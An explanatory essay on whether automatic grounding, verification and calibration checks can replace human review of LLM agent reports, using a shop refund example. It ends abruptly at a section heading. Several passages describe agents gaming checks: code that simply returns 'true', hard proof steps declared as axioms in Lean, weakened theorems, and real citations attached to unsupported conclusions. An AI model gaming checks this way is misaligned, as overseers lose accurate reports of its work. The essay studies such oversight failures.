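# Can automatic grounding and calibration checks replace human review of LLM analysis?

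## The checks, and the claim that they can replace reviewers

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text. Developers have connected these models to tools such as databases, search engines and environments for running code. A model that works through a task by calling tools over many steps is called an agent. Companies and researchers now use agents for analysis. Given a question, an agent gathers data and writes a report, often faster than anyone can check it.

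In a grounding check, ordinary software confirms that each statement in a report cites a real source or tool result, and that the report's numbers match it. Software can also hold the report's stated confidence to fixed rules, which are meant to make it calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements given 80% confidence prove right. People disagree about how much of a human reviewer's work these programs can take over.

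### From question to report

The agent turns the question into tool calls, such as database queries, and reads each result before deciding what to call next. The software around the model records each call with its input and result, and this record is the trace. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trace" more broadly, for everything in the run including the model's reasoning, but a check needs only the calls and their results. The agent then writes a report made up of findings, each of which is one assertion with the evidence it cites and any confidence it states.

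*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes such a system diagnosing computer failures. When an alert arrives, a coordinating program sends out specialist agents for storage, network and so on. Each agent queries live measurements, and the coordinator merges their findings into one account of the cause. Kamelhar, an engineer at Oracle, worries that this account mixes measurements with the model's inferences, and that the two look alike on the page. For example, it might include a tool's reading that a processor ran above 95% and the model's inference that this probably caused the slowdown.

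A human reviewer gets the report and, in a good set-up, the trace. Part of the work is clerical, such as opening the cited call, checking that the number is there, and redoing the division. It is harder to write down how the reviewer judges whether the query counted the right thing, what else could explain the result, whether the evidence deserves the confidence, and whether somebody is about to spend money based on the result. The reviewer then signs or refuses to sign, so there is a person to ask if the finding turns out to be wrong.

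### One finding, five checks

For example, a shop manager might ask an agent with a database tool why refunds are up. The agent's answer includes the claim "Refunds rose 18% in March because of the price change [call 7], high confidence". Call 7 returned 500 refunds for February and 590 for March.

A program can check little in a finding written only as a sentence, so suppose the agent must also record, for each finding, the call it cites, the values it took from that call, the operation it performed on them, the result, and its confidence (low, medium or high).

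The format check reads only this record and none of the refunds. It confirms that every field is there and holds the right kind of entry, and it returns "passed". If the agent had left out the citation or written "fairly sure" for its confidence, the check would have returned "failed".

Next, the existence check finds call 7 in the trace and confirms that it belongs to this run and ended without an error, so the citation passes. An agent that made six calls and cited a seventh would fail. The check is worth having, but it doesn't establish that the answer matches what the tool returned. In an example from the blog of vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, a tool returns correct facts about the Eiffel Tower, but the model's answer gives a construction date of 1950 and a height of 500 metres. Users trust such an answer because they can see that the model called a tool.

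So the number match compares the values in the record, 500 and 590, with what call 7 returned, and they pass again. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a protocol from the World Bank, gives four kinds of match. The displayed number may have to equal the stored one exactly, agree after rounding to a set number of decimals, agree after a change of scale (0.59 thousand for 590), or fall within a set tolerance, provided the text says "about" or similar. The choice affects which errors are caught. Solatorio's opening example of the harm to prevent is a model that gives Philippine growth as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. But the protocol allows a policy of rounding to whole numbers, under which that same 6% is marked "verified".

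The 18% figure does not appear in call 7, so matching cannot confirm it. The recomputation check calculates (590 − 500) / 500 = 0.18, so the figure passes. If the agent had divided by March's figure instead of February's, it would have written 15%, and the check would have caught the error.

The last check is the confidence rule, which sets a fixed limit on the confidence a finding may state, based on the kind or amount of evidence it cites. Suppose the shop's rule allows "high" confidence for any finding that cites at least one tool result with matching numbers, and only "low" for a finding that cites none. The refund finding cites one such result, so it passes.

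That makes five passes for a finding that blames the price change, though call 7 holds two monthly counts and nothing about prices.

### Passed, failed, unresolved

Suppose instead that the trace file is damaged and the result of call 7 will not load, so the finding can't be confirmed or refuted. If the check can only return "passed" or "failed", passing the finding would mark it as verified when it isn't, and failing it would mix real mismatches with broken files, so people would stop looking at the flag. The check needs a third value, "unresolved", for cases it lacks the information or authority to decide.

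Several working systems do something similar with output they cannot verify. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests agents with a validator that contains no language model. It labels a task "not_verifiable" and leaves it out of the score if it cannot reconstruct a correct answer. Solatorio's protocol leaves a number "bare" if the model has not tied it to a stored value, and flags it if the comparison with that value fails. *AllPath* (2026) reports that a trading agent in live use produced an analysis that the software could not parse. Its developers concluded that such output should go to a person and that the system should never execute a trade by default.

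The refund finding needs the third value even with its trace intact, because none of the five checks covered the words "because of the price change". A system that reports only on what it examined will show five passes and an overall pass. A more accurate system would mark the causal clause as unresolved and queue it for someone to read. To make this possible, designers must build the software to track the words it did not examine, which is more work than adding a label.

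### Where language models come back in

All five checks are deterministic, meaning they apply fixed rules, without a language model, and always give the same result for the same input. They cannot evaluate what a sentence means. Developers use an LLM judge for that, which is a language model that grades the output of a language model.

The two are easy to confuse because judges often have names that sound like measuring instruments. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, a 2026 project page from the US standards institute, describes three "probes" that run on every citation in a report. The faithfulness probe checks whether the source supports the claim. The completeness probe checks whether the text conveys the source's full message or only the convenient part. The sufficiency probe checks whether the source is strong enough evidence for the claim, which is the right test for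 the refund finding, since two counts are thin evidence for a cause. But NIST states that each probe is a language model with a written rubric, so its answer may well be correct but isn't guaranteed the way the result of a subtraction is.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names three ways judges go wrong. A model tends to be lenient with its own output, a generator can learn over many rounds to produce whatever the judge scores highly, and the same judge may score the same text differently on two runs. The paper advises using a deterministic check wherever one exists and never letting a model grade itself.

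Many systems mix the two. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) a deterministic program directs six roles played by language models and folds their results, including an "unresolved residue", into a verdict. Kamelhar's system has a judge sort a report's claims into grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary (a compatible second perspective), and each claim then counts by the type of its evidence, with a tool result at or near 1 and an inference lower. Write G, U, X and K for the total weights of the four groups, and ρ for a penalty between 0 and 1. The score is

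S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K).

The report goes out if the score S is at least 0.80. The agents investigate again if S is below 0.65, and the system rewrites the summary if S is in between. The refund finding can be split into the rise, with weight 1, and its cause, an inference with an illustrative weight of 0.6. If the judge labels the cause ungrounded, S = 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 and the investigation reopens. If the judge labels it grounded, S = 1 and the report goes out. The arithmetic is repeatable, but the result depends on a language model's label.

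Whether a hard-coded checker or an LLM judge does better depends on what is being checked. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 tasks that agents had carried out in desktop software. The hard-coded verifier agreed with the humans on 113 tasks and the LLM judge on 95, largely because the verifier could inspect the final state of the application while the judge worked from screenshots. On text, LLM judges did better. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) tested value-matching rules on 2,700 model responses in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The score is the chance that a method ranks a faulty response as riskier than a sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. The rules scored 0.64 and two LLM judges about 0.84. The rules reached only 0.67 even on text written from structured records, where Răduță and colleagues call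 them a strong signal. The company behind the paper sells a system that includes such rules and deserves credit for publishing this result, though the test used a minimal rebuild of the rules without the rest of the product.

It makes sense to sort the questions before choosing the checker. Microsoft (2026) engineers did this for a tool that writes up incidents. Their registry marks whether software must copy each output field from the source without a model, or whether the field needs a model's interpretation. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, settle each question about a medical paper with the least demanding mechanism that suffices, and turn to a person or a model only where the question needs interpretation. Sorting every question this way gives a layered scheme, shown here for the refund finding.

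| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Does call 7 exist, and do 500, 590 and 18% agree with it? | Lookup and arithmetic |
| Has anyone altered the stored result since the run? | File hashes and logs |
| Is the refund table an approved source, and recent enough? | Rules set by the shop |
| Do the two counts support the sentence as written? | LLM judge, tested against human labels |
| Did the price change cause the rise, or did something else? | An analyst, perhaps with a model's help |
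| Should the shop reverse the price change? | An accountable person with the full record |

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that checks can replace human review may mean that they replace it entirely, so that a finding that passes is released without anyone reading it. It may mean that checks replace only the routine part, such as lookups and sums, and people do the rest. Or it may mean only that checks prepare the material, so that a person who still reads everything can read it faster and with the evidence at hand.

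The weakest claim, that the checks help human reviewers, is also the most common. NIST wants an audit trail that "helps users assess" what an agent did. Nam and colleagues present their checks as a trail for a human to verify and say explicitly that they are not a replacement for peer review.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) takes the middle position for translating mathematics into a language that a proof checker can read. Auditing agents make the simple repairs, every edited statement goes through the verification check again, and experts handle the subtle cases. A human still reviews the work at every stage, and only a human may approve a theorem that the check has rejected, for instance because the source contains a misprint. Anthropic takes a similar position on testing agents, favoring deterministic graders where possible, LLM graders where necessary, and only occasional human review once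 the system has proved robust.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the strongest version of this claim for data analysis. Kleppmann (2025) comes closest in *Prediction*, but he is writing about computer code with a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do. Proving that code meets its specification used to take a great deal of work. For the operating-system kernel seL4, 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects LLMs to write the proofs, while a small, trusted program rejects every invalid one, "so that we can skip human review and still be sure that it works".

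The software company StrongDM goes further in practice, with a rule that humans must not review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). McCarthy's team found ordinary tests too rigid and too easy to cheat, so it moved from these deterministic checks to scenarios kept outside the code, with LLM judges estimating what share of runs would satisfy a user.

### The case for letting the checks decide

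There is a good case for the strongest version of the claim, even without an advocate. Software can check every finding at almost no cost, while a person with an afternoon can read only a sample. *NOMOS* (2026) turned a written airline policy into fixed rules that approve or refuse an agent's actions. The rules took about 3 microseconds per decision, whereas an LLM verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and lengthened the runs by 74%. Success rates did not differ significantly, so the gain was in time and model calls. With a weaker model as verifier, though, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts fell to 16%, compared with 32% with the rules.

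Deterministic checks are also repeatable. They give the same verdict each time, and anyone who doubts it can run them again, whereas reviewers may disagree with each other or with their own earlier judgments. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* replayed 10,396 stored tool calls and reproduced every result exactly, apart from run-time dates in forecasts. However, it used a simulator, and live data can change between runs, as a refund table does when late refunds come in. On 85 runs that three people had also judged, the validator and the people disagreed 18 times. A closer look supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the people in none. That closer look relied on the same replayed reference answers as the validator, so the result somewhat overstates the validator's accuracy, but people plainly do misjudge things that a lookup would settle.

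The best argument for adding a string comparison to an LLM judge is that the judge is prone to the same plausible mistakes as the model it grades, so when the two agree, both may be wrong. How plausible an answer sounds doesn't affect a string comparison, and Răduță and colleagues base their design on this. A judge that catches 95% of unsupported answers still lets through one in twenty. If a second layer also catches 95% and fails independently, the two together let through one in 400. This holds only for errors that both layers can detect. In the refund finding, the rules don't check the causal clause, so only the judge can catch an error there.

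Developers already tend to use automatic checks instead of human reviewers where they can. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined a public library of 50 recipes for running agents unattended, most of them about code. The main test of success was a deterministic check or a rule applied to the text in 35 recipes, a model's judgement in 11, and a person's in one. Macedo did not run the recipes, so the count shows which tests their designers prefer but not whether those tests work.

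### The case for keeping people

Kleppmann himself raises the main objection, which is that once proof is automatic, the difficulty moves to the specification, and someone has to know whether the properties proved are the ones people cared about. Code can at least have a specification, but it is unclear what one would look like for "why are refunds up?" Nam and colleagues note that clinical writing has no ready-made verifier, so they had to build their checks one question at a time. A shop's refund analysis has no ready-made verifier either. Each of the five checks above covers a question that somebody thought of beforehand.

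Checks can also be wrong in ways that only reading reveals. Anthropic reports that one of its models initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score was 95%. Rerunning the grader would not have exposed the error, because it would have rejected the same answer every time. Anthropic's rule is not to trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. It concedes that reading them is slow, tiring and patchy in coverage, as human review generally is.

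An agent can learn to pass a fixed check without doing useful work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* praises deterministic tests because a model cannot talk its way past them, but McCarthy recalls that early agents learned to write code that just returned "true", which passes a narrow test and does nothing useful. Similarly, an agent under pressure to produce findings that pass a grounding check can cite a real call with real numbers and attach any conclusion to them.

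Replacing reviewers with checks also raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) uses StrongDM's rule to argue that unreviewed output inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. This objection would stand even if the checks made fewer mistakes than people. If the shop reverses its price change because of the refund finding and loses money, the manager will want to know who approved the analysis but will have only a list of five passed checks.

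## What a passed grounding check proves

Every entry on the manager's list would be accurate, but the refund finding would still mislead by suggesting a surge. From February to March, the shop's refunds rose 18%, from 500 to 590, while its orders rose 24%, from 10,000 to 12,400. The share of orders that ended in a refund therefore fell from 5.0% to 4.8%.

The conclusion fails because it leaves out the number of orders and names a cause that call 7 cannot support. The cause might still be real. If the price change was a cut, it may have brought in the extra orders, and the refunds with them. That would be good news, but the manager will read the finding as bad news. All five checks pass either way because none of them involves the number of orders.

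### Six questions to ask of a finding

A reviewer can ask six things of a finding, and they get harder in roughly this order:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words or number?
3. Is the arithmetic right?
4. Does the source support the finding?
5. Is that evidence enough?
6. Did the agent leave out anything relevant?

A program can settle existence, content and arithmetic by comparing items stored in the record, but a pass proves less than it seems to. A matching number shows that 590 is in call 7, but the query behind call 7 might have counted cancelled orders as refunds. An exact quotation can stop just before an "unless" that limits the claim. Recalculating the 18% shows that the agent divided correctly, but not that growth in the raw count was the right thing to calculate.

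The program would have to compare a sentence's meaning with the evidence to judge whether the evidence supports it, and the record has no field for meaning. Rules about wording can catch some unsupported findings. The shop could ban "because", "due to" and "caused by" from any finding that cites only counts, which would have stopped the refund finding. But the rule would have allowed "After the price change, refunds jumped 18%", which leaves most readers believing that the price change caused the increase. It would also have stopped "We cannot say that refunds rose because of the price change", which is what the agent should have written.

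Whether the evidence is enough depends on what else could explain it and what somebody plans to do next. Two counts are enough for a line in a weekly email, but they are weak evidence for reversing a price change. Fixed rules can decide whether evidence is enough where specialists have already agreed on a standard. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) gave a language model fictional medical cases and checked its diagnoses with a fixed rule. For suspected appendicitis, the rule was the Alvarado score, which clinicians compute from eight inputs, including a neutrophil count. If inputs were missing, the program returned the range of scores still possible. One case had a range of 3 to 8, too wide to support the model's definite diagnosis. Another had a range of 7 to 9, which is high risk whatever the missing test would have shown. An earlier, simpler rule had flagged all three of the model's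 overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct.

Three cases is a very small sample, and Yin both adjusted the simpler rule and settled the disputed diagnosis. Still, this is a fair example of a program deciding whether there is enough evidence. It was possible because medical researchers had already developed and validated the score, and a shop has no such score for refunds.

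Omission is the hardest of the six because the program sees only a finding and its cited evidence, not what the agent left out. After the refund mistake, the shop can add a rule that any finding about a change in a count must also cite the total it is a share of. That would catch the same mistake next time, but somebody still has to decide whether the right total is orders or items, and whether a refund paid in March belongs with March's orders or with the February order it reverses. The rule also wouldn't catch a different omission, such as a faulty zip in one line of jackets. Programs can take over more of the checking as rules are added, but each rule needs a person who knows what could go wrong.

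### A check is only as good as its specification

A check's specification sets what counts as passing, and it often starts as a written policy that somebody has to turn into code. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking a model's work against such policies, requires this translation to be sound, meaning that the code agrees with the written rule on every input, and complete, meaning that every rule in the policy has some code behind it. A program can't check a vague rule such as "respond as soon as possible" until someone chooses a new, specific rule to replace it, such as "respond within two minutes". Soundness and completeness are also relative to the policy, so a shop whose policy has no rule about denominators could translate it perfectly and still release the refund finding.

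Railway engineers have faced this problem with much more at stake. In 2019 a French high-speed train ran through a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. The investigators recommended that those who evaluate the validation of train-control data explicitly use testing and formal proof. Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* how their company, CLEARSY, checks such data, which includes speed limits, gradients and the positions of transmitters fixed to the track. A typical rule requires two transmitters in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. A language model drafts the rules in a mathematical notation, and people review them. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions hold, then applies the rules to the data.

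Lecomte and Germain extracted 147 rules from four European specifications. Only 43 can be checked from the track data as the software reads it. The rest require decoding the transmitters' messages bit by bit, simulating the train's onboard computer, or knowing how staff operate the line. The team had written programs to check 22 of the 43, along with 60 rules of their own about engineering practice and consistency. A dataset could break any of the other 125 official rules and still pass. Among the remaining risks, Lecomte and Germain list errors that go unseen because no rule covers them and errors that get through because a rule is wrong.

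Their reporting is a good model for grounding checks. On a test track with deliberate mistakes, 28 of 42 rules returned "OK" and seven returned a violation, each matching a planted mistake. The other seven returned "NONE" because the track had nothing for them to check. For example, a track with no loops cannot break the rule on loop length, so an "OK" there would have been worthless. They also publish the total of 147, so a reader can see how much of the standard the checks cover. The shop cannot do the same, because nobody has written down everything a refund analysis must get right.

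### Who supplies the specification

Yin's main proposal, the Verification Autonomy Levels, was published in August 2026. This scale rates checks of this kind by where their specification comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the specification | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model under test | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules drawn from the problem's own text or code | The output matches the rules |
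| L2 | An independent source of truth, such as known answers or measurements | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | One property, written in a form that a program can always decide | No answer is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | A universal checker for any property | Cannot exist |

The number match on the refund finding is at L1. So is the recalculation, because it certifies the calculation and not the answer. But the agent filled in the record that these checks read. It chose call 7, the two values and the operation. The software checks independently whether (590 − 500) / 500 equals 0.18, but the model under test chose that calculation, so in Yin's terms that part of the scheme is L0. Yin had the same problem with a system for solving mathematics. Its checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, and then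 the language model gave it the wrong sub-problems to check.

Yin also explains why testing proposed answers cannot show that none is missing. Let C be the set of answers that a system proposes, and let P(x) mean that x is a correct answer. Testing the proposals can establish

for every c in C, P(c).

A reader who sees "verified" tends to assume something more:

for every x, if P(x) then x is in C.

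Neither statement implies the other. One of Yin's problems had two correct answers, 0 and 2, and the system proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem correctly gave a pass, but further testing of 2 would never have found 0. The fix was to have a program solve the whole equation and compare its set of solutions with the system's, which gave a fail. For the refunds, C contains one explanation, the price change. Testing that explanation more thoroughly would not add the growth in orders to C, and no equation gives all the reasons for a month's refunds. Yin concludes that open questions about the world, such as fact-checking and diagnosis, can get no higher than L2.

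The logic is sound, and Yin calls it a matter of definition, but the ceiling at L2 matters less in practice than it first appears. A company can turn an open question into a closed one by declaring what an answer must cover. If it requires every refund analysis to break refunds down by order volume, product and delivery firm, a program can confirm that no item on the list is missing. Yin allows for this as completeness within a declared domain. The list itself may be incomplete, but a good one might catch most of the omissions that cost money. The scale doesn't measure reliability, as Yin says, so it can't reflect that benefit. The input filter in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which relies on a language model, rates L0 and guarantees nothing, yet it stopped both kinds of attack that Yin tried on it, in 30 runs of each.

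The experiments are weak evidence. Yin is the sole author of the preprint, and the case studies use one family of models. On 20 mathematics problems, the full checking system scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the language model on its own scored 20 every time. Language models that applied the scale agreed well with one another (0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less well with Yin (0.43 to 0.55), and nobody independent has tried it. So the exact level of a given check is open to dispute. The argument about missing answers doesn't depend on these experiments, since anyone can verify it on paper.

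### Formal proof

Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee of any fixed check. Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a fully detailed mathematical proof follows from the axioms and the stated assumptions. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) presents a system in which language models propose new theorems about cause and effect in statistics, write them in Lean and prove them. If Lean accepts a proof, the reasoning has no gaps, no matter how unreliable the model that wrote it, and no human referee can guarantee that.

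However, Lean checks the theorem it receives, which may not be the one in the paper. Tan and Syrgkanis saw this in their own runs. In one, an agent declared the difficult steps to be axioms, so Lean accepted them without proof. In another, the model changed an assumption and proved a weaker result than the paper claimed. They also warn of definitions so empty that everything satisfies them, which makes any theorem about them true but worthless.

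Software catches some of this. Lean will list the axioms behind any theorem on request, and a scan rejects files with unfinished proofs. Lean can't detect an empty definition, so someone has to read the statement. In this system, language models compare each formal statement with the English claim it stands for, and two models go over the whole set again at the end. Tan and Syrgkanis concede in their limitations that this audit is itself a task for a language model and that they have not estimated how often it errs. That is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that the audit guarantees a match. Because the theorems are new, models also wrote both the English claims and the formal statements, and there is no trusted human version to compare either with.

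Tan and Syrgkanis's best result depends on a bound that the system did not prove, taken from an earlier published paper. They handle this very well by listing the bound as an assumption in the formal theorem, with its source, so a reader can see which part of the result Lean has checked.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied how often language models make errors in translating English problems into logic that don't change the solver's verdict. In their simplest example, the translation turns "greater than" into "less than", but both versions have a solution, so the solver returns the same verdict. They compared each translation with a reference version, using the solver to look for any situation in which one holds and the other doesn't. Of 950 translations of 197 problems, 260 (27%) produced the expected verdict without being equivalent to the reference.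 The 950 exclude translations that would not run, and a translation can differ from the reference and still be a fair reading of the English.

The solver's verdict doesn't help find these 260. If a faithful and an unfaithful translation get the same verdict, any score based on the verdict alone is also the same for both. That is no better than guessing, which scores 0.5 on the scale Răduță and colleagues used for their value-matching rules. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to check translations, and it scored 0.96 without seeing the reference. Their model is a good way to check the translation, but it is an LLM judge and doesn't offer the solver's guarantee.

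Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a check of this kind to businesses. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document of rules, such as an employee benefits policy, and the service extracts logical rules and variables from it. Language models then translate each chatbot answer into those variables, and a solver determines whether the answer is consistent with the rules. AWS tells customers to review the extracted rules and test the translation, and warns that a "VALID" result covers only what the variables capture. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late, and the claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The refund finding likewise passes because no field records the orders.

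The advertising is bolder. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. That figure is a best case, and it doesn't give the missed error rate, the share of wrong answers that the check lets through. The remaining errors presumably come from translating text into logic, since a sound solver doesn't produce false proofs and the documentation says accuracy depends on how well the language models translate. Elsewhere AWS advises that the method needs precise, formal rules and doesn't suit subjective decisions that call for human judgment.

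Software can also help people check a specification. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a tool for analyzing the policies that determine who can access what in a cloud system. Administrators often struggle to confirm that such a policy permits what they intend. The tool computes which requests a policy allows, has a language model simplify the description, and rejects any simplification that differs too much from the computed set. In a user study, on the hardest part of the task, people reviewing policy changes were right 39% of the time without the tool and 93% with it. Administrators still have to know which requests the policy should allow.

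A formal proof that the price change added 90 refunds would need an assumption, for instance that March would have matched February's 500 if prices had stayed the same. The conclusion follows from that assumption and the two counts, so Lean would accept the proof. Whether to believe the assumption depends on why orders grew by 24%, which the proof doesn't address.

### Repeatable errors

Like the CORE-Bench grader, a deterministic check with a mistake in its rules repeats that mistake every time, so a thousand passes aren't reassuring if the same gap let them all through. Until the shop adds a rule about denominators, its check will pass every finding that misreports sales growth as a surge in refunds.

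Repeatability does make errors easier to repair. If the manager learns of the missing denominator in June, the shop can add the rule, rerun the check on every stored finding since January, and by the afternoon have a list of the ones to reopen. After a human reviewer's bad week, there is no comparable procedure to rerun. But the check's own log for those months contains only passes, so the error has to be discovered another way, such as through a customer's complaint or by a person reading a sample of the passed findings.

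### What theory rules out

Even a better program could not replace the human reviewer on every question, because Yin's L5, a checker that is complete for any property, cannot exist. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, proves that no general procedure can decide what arbitrary programs will do, and matters of taste have no correct answer to find. There is still plenty of room for checkers with narrower aims.

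*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting whether a language model produces false statements as a game. There is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it, and one of them is the real world. A detector receives true statements about the real world one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. The detector can also check whether the model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether everything the model produces is true. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

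For most collections of possible worlds, no detector can succeed if it learns only from true statements. Suppose, for example, that a model claims a shop will have stock on every future day. In one possible world this is true. In the others, the stock runs out after day 1, or after day 2, and so on. An opponent keeps showing the detector the statement "there is stock on day 1". Since day 1 may be the last day with stock, a successful detector must eventually guess that the model's claim is false. The opponent then repeats the statement for day 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then moves on to day 3, and so on forever. The opponent eventually shows the statement for every day, so the model's claim is true, but the detector has wrongly judged it false infinitely many times.

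Karbasi and colleagues prove in general that detection is possible exactly when an algorithm could work out which world is the real one from true statements alone. Earlier work had shown that few collections of worlds allow this. The paper's example, which the proof doesn't rely on, treats each world as the set of multiples of some whole number. It is a poor illustration because the smallest number on the list eventually identifies the world.

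The result reverses if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false: detection becomes possible for every collection that the theory covers. The detector waits until it receives a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If the stock runs out after day 5, the label on day 6 is enough for the detector to catch the error.

These theorems rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the possible worlds can be numbered in a list, every statement is clearly true or false, the data contain no mistakes, the model answers no prompts, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that most of these favor the detector, so a task that is impossible even then will be no easier in practice. But the detector must also handle the worst possible order of examples, and it assesses the model as a whole. The shop wants to check one finding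 at a time and would use a detector that caught most of the bad ones, which the negative theorem does not rule out.

The positive theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that every statement eventually gets a correct label and sets no limit on how long that takes. In practice, a checker generally needs to learn from bad analyses marked as bad as well as from good ones, and someone has to supply them. Karbasi and colleagues do not establish how many bad examples are needed.

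## What a calibration check can establish

Checking calibration requires labelled examples too. The shop's software can enforce a confidence rule on the refund finding as soon as the agent writes it, but nobody can tell whether the agent's "high" is calibrated until someone has worked out which of its past "high" findings were right. People confuse enforcing a confidence rule with checking calibration because both concern the confidence printed beside a finding.

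### A rule for one finding, a measurement for many

The shop's first rule allowed "high" confidence for any finding that cites one tool result with matching numbers. If the manager tightens the rule to require two sources, the software lowers the refund finding to "medium" because it cites only call 7. The software does this without checking whether the price change caused anything. But the agent can satisfy the new rule by running a second query on the same refund table. The software only counts citations, so it can't detect that both results come from one table unless somebody records where each result gets its data.

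Some confidence rules have provable properties. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a program that compares a model's first answer with one or two further answers and then reports a confidence. If the first answer is readable, the further answers can lower the reported confidence below what the model stated with the first answer, but can't raise it above that. Chejarla says that this is algebra and doesn't guarantee calibration.

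Calibration is a property of a set of findings. One wrong finding stated at 80% is no evidence of bad calibration, since one in five such findings should be wrong. To check findings stated with "high" confidence, the shop has to decide what "high" means, say 90%, and find out how many of them were right. An analyst can label each finding right or wrong by redoing the work, or the label can come from an experiment, such as restoring the old price for half the customers, or from later events. A forecast of April's refunds can be labelled on 1 May, but an explanation of March's refunds may never be. This skews the measurement, because the easiest findings to label are mostly lookups and sums, which the agent is also most likely to get right.

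Another problem with the refund finding is that its single "high" confidence rating covers both a correct 18% and an unsupported cause. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) splits each response into single claims and gives each its own confidence score, because readers can't tell from one overall score which sentence to trust.

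### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the labelled findings into bins by stated confidence. For each bin, take the difference between the average stated confidence and the share of findings that were right. Then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more findings:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the number of findings, n_b the number in bin b, conf_b their average stated confidence and acc_b the share that were right. If the agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 findings and 70 are right, they all fall in one bin and the ECE is |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20. If it also states 60% confidence in each of another 100 findings and 55 of those are right, the ECE becomes 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

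Calibration errors can cancel out within a bin. Suppose the agent states 82% confidence in 50 findings, all of them right, and 98% in another 50, of which 40 are right. In a single bin from 80% to 100%, the average stated confidence and the share of findings that are right are both 90%. The ECE is therefore zero, even though the agent did worse on the findings it was more confident about. Narrower bins would reveal this, but each would hold fewer findings, so chance would affect the result more.

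The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right finding and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The 100 findings in the last example score 0.112, but would have scored 0.09 if the stated probability had been 90% for all of them.

### Calibrated and useless

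Suppose 70% of the agent's findings are right in the long run, and the software overwrites every stated confidence with 70%. Calibration is now perfect, with an ECE of zero. But a manager who has time to read only 30 of 100 findings can't use the stated confidences to choose which ones. On the ranking scale that Răduță and colleagues used, these confidences score 0.5, the same as guessing.

Fitted corrections have the same limit. Once the shop has labels and learns that findings its agent states at 90% are right 70% of the time, it can correct the numbers. Temperature scaling converts each stated probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back to a probability. Correcting 90% to 70% takes a T of about 2.6, which also lowers 98% to 82%. Platt scaling fits two constants, a slope and a shift. As long as the slope is positive, neither method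 changes the order of the findings. If the agent stated 90% for every finding, the corrected probability is 70% for every finding, and the manager still can't use it to choose between them.

In tests by Abbasli and colleagues on models that are now old, Platt scaling cut the ECE of a small Llama model on trivia questions from 0.046 to 0.013, but a measure of how well the confidence picks out answers to keep stayed at 0.523. For GPT-4, Platt scaling raised the ECE on the same questions from 0.101 to 0.232, although the paper's text reports that such corrections reduced error on every model.

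A model's stated confidence can help with ranking even if the percentages are inaccurate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its probability of settling each one. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. The probabilities scored 0.714 on the ranking scale, which is good enough to help someone decide which attempts to look at first but far too weak for deciding which results need no reading.

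### How well calibrated current models are

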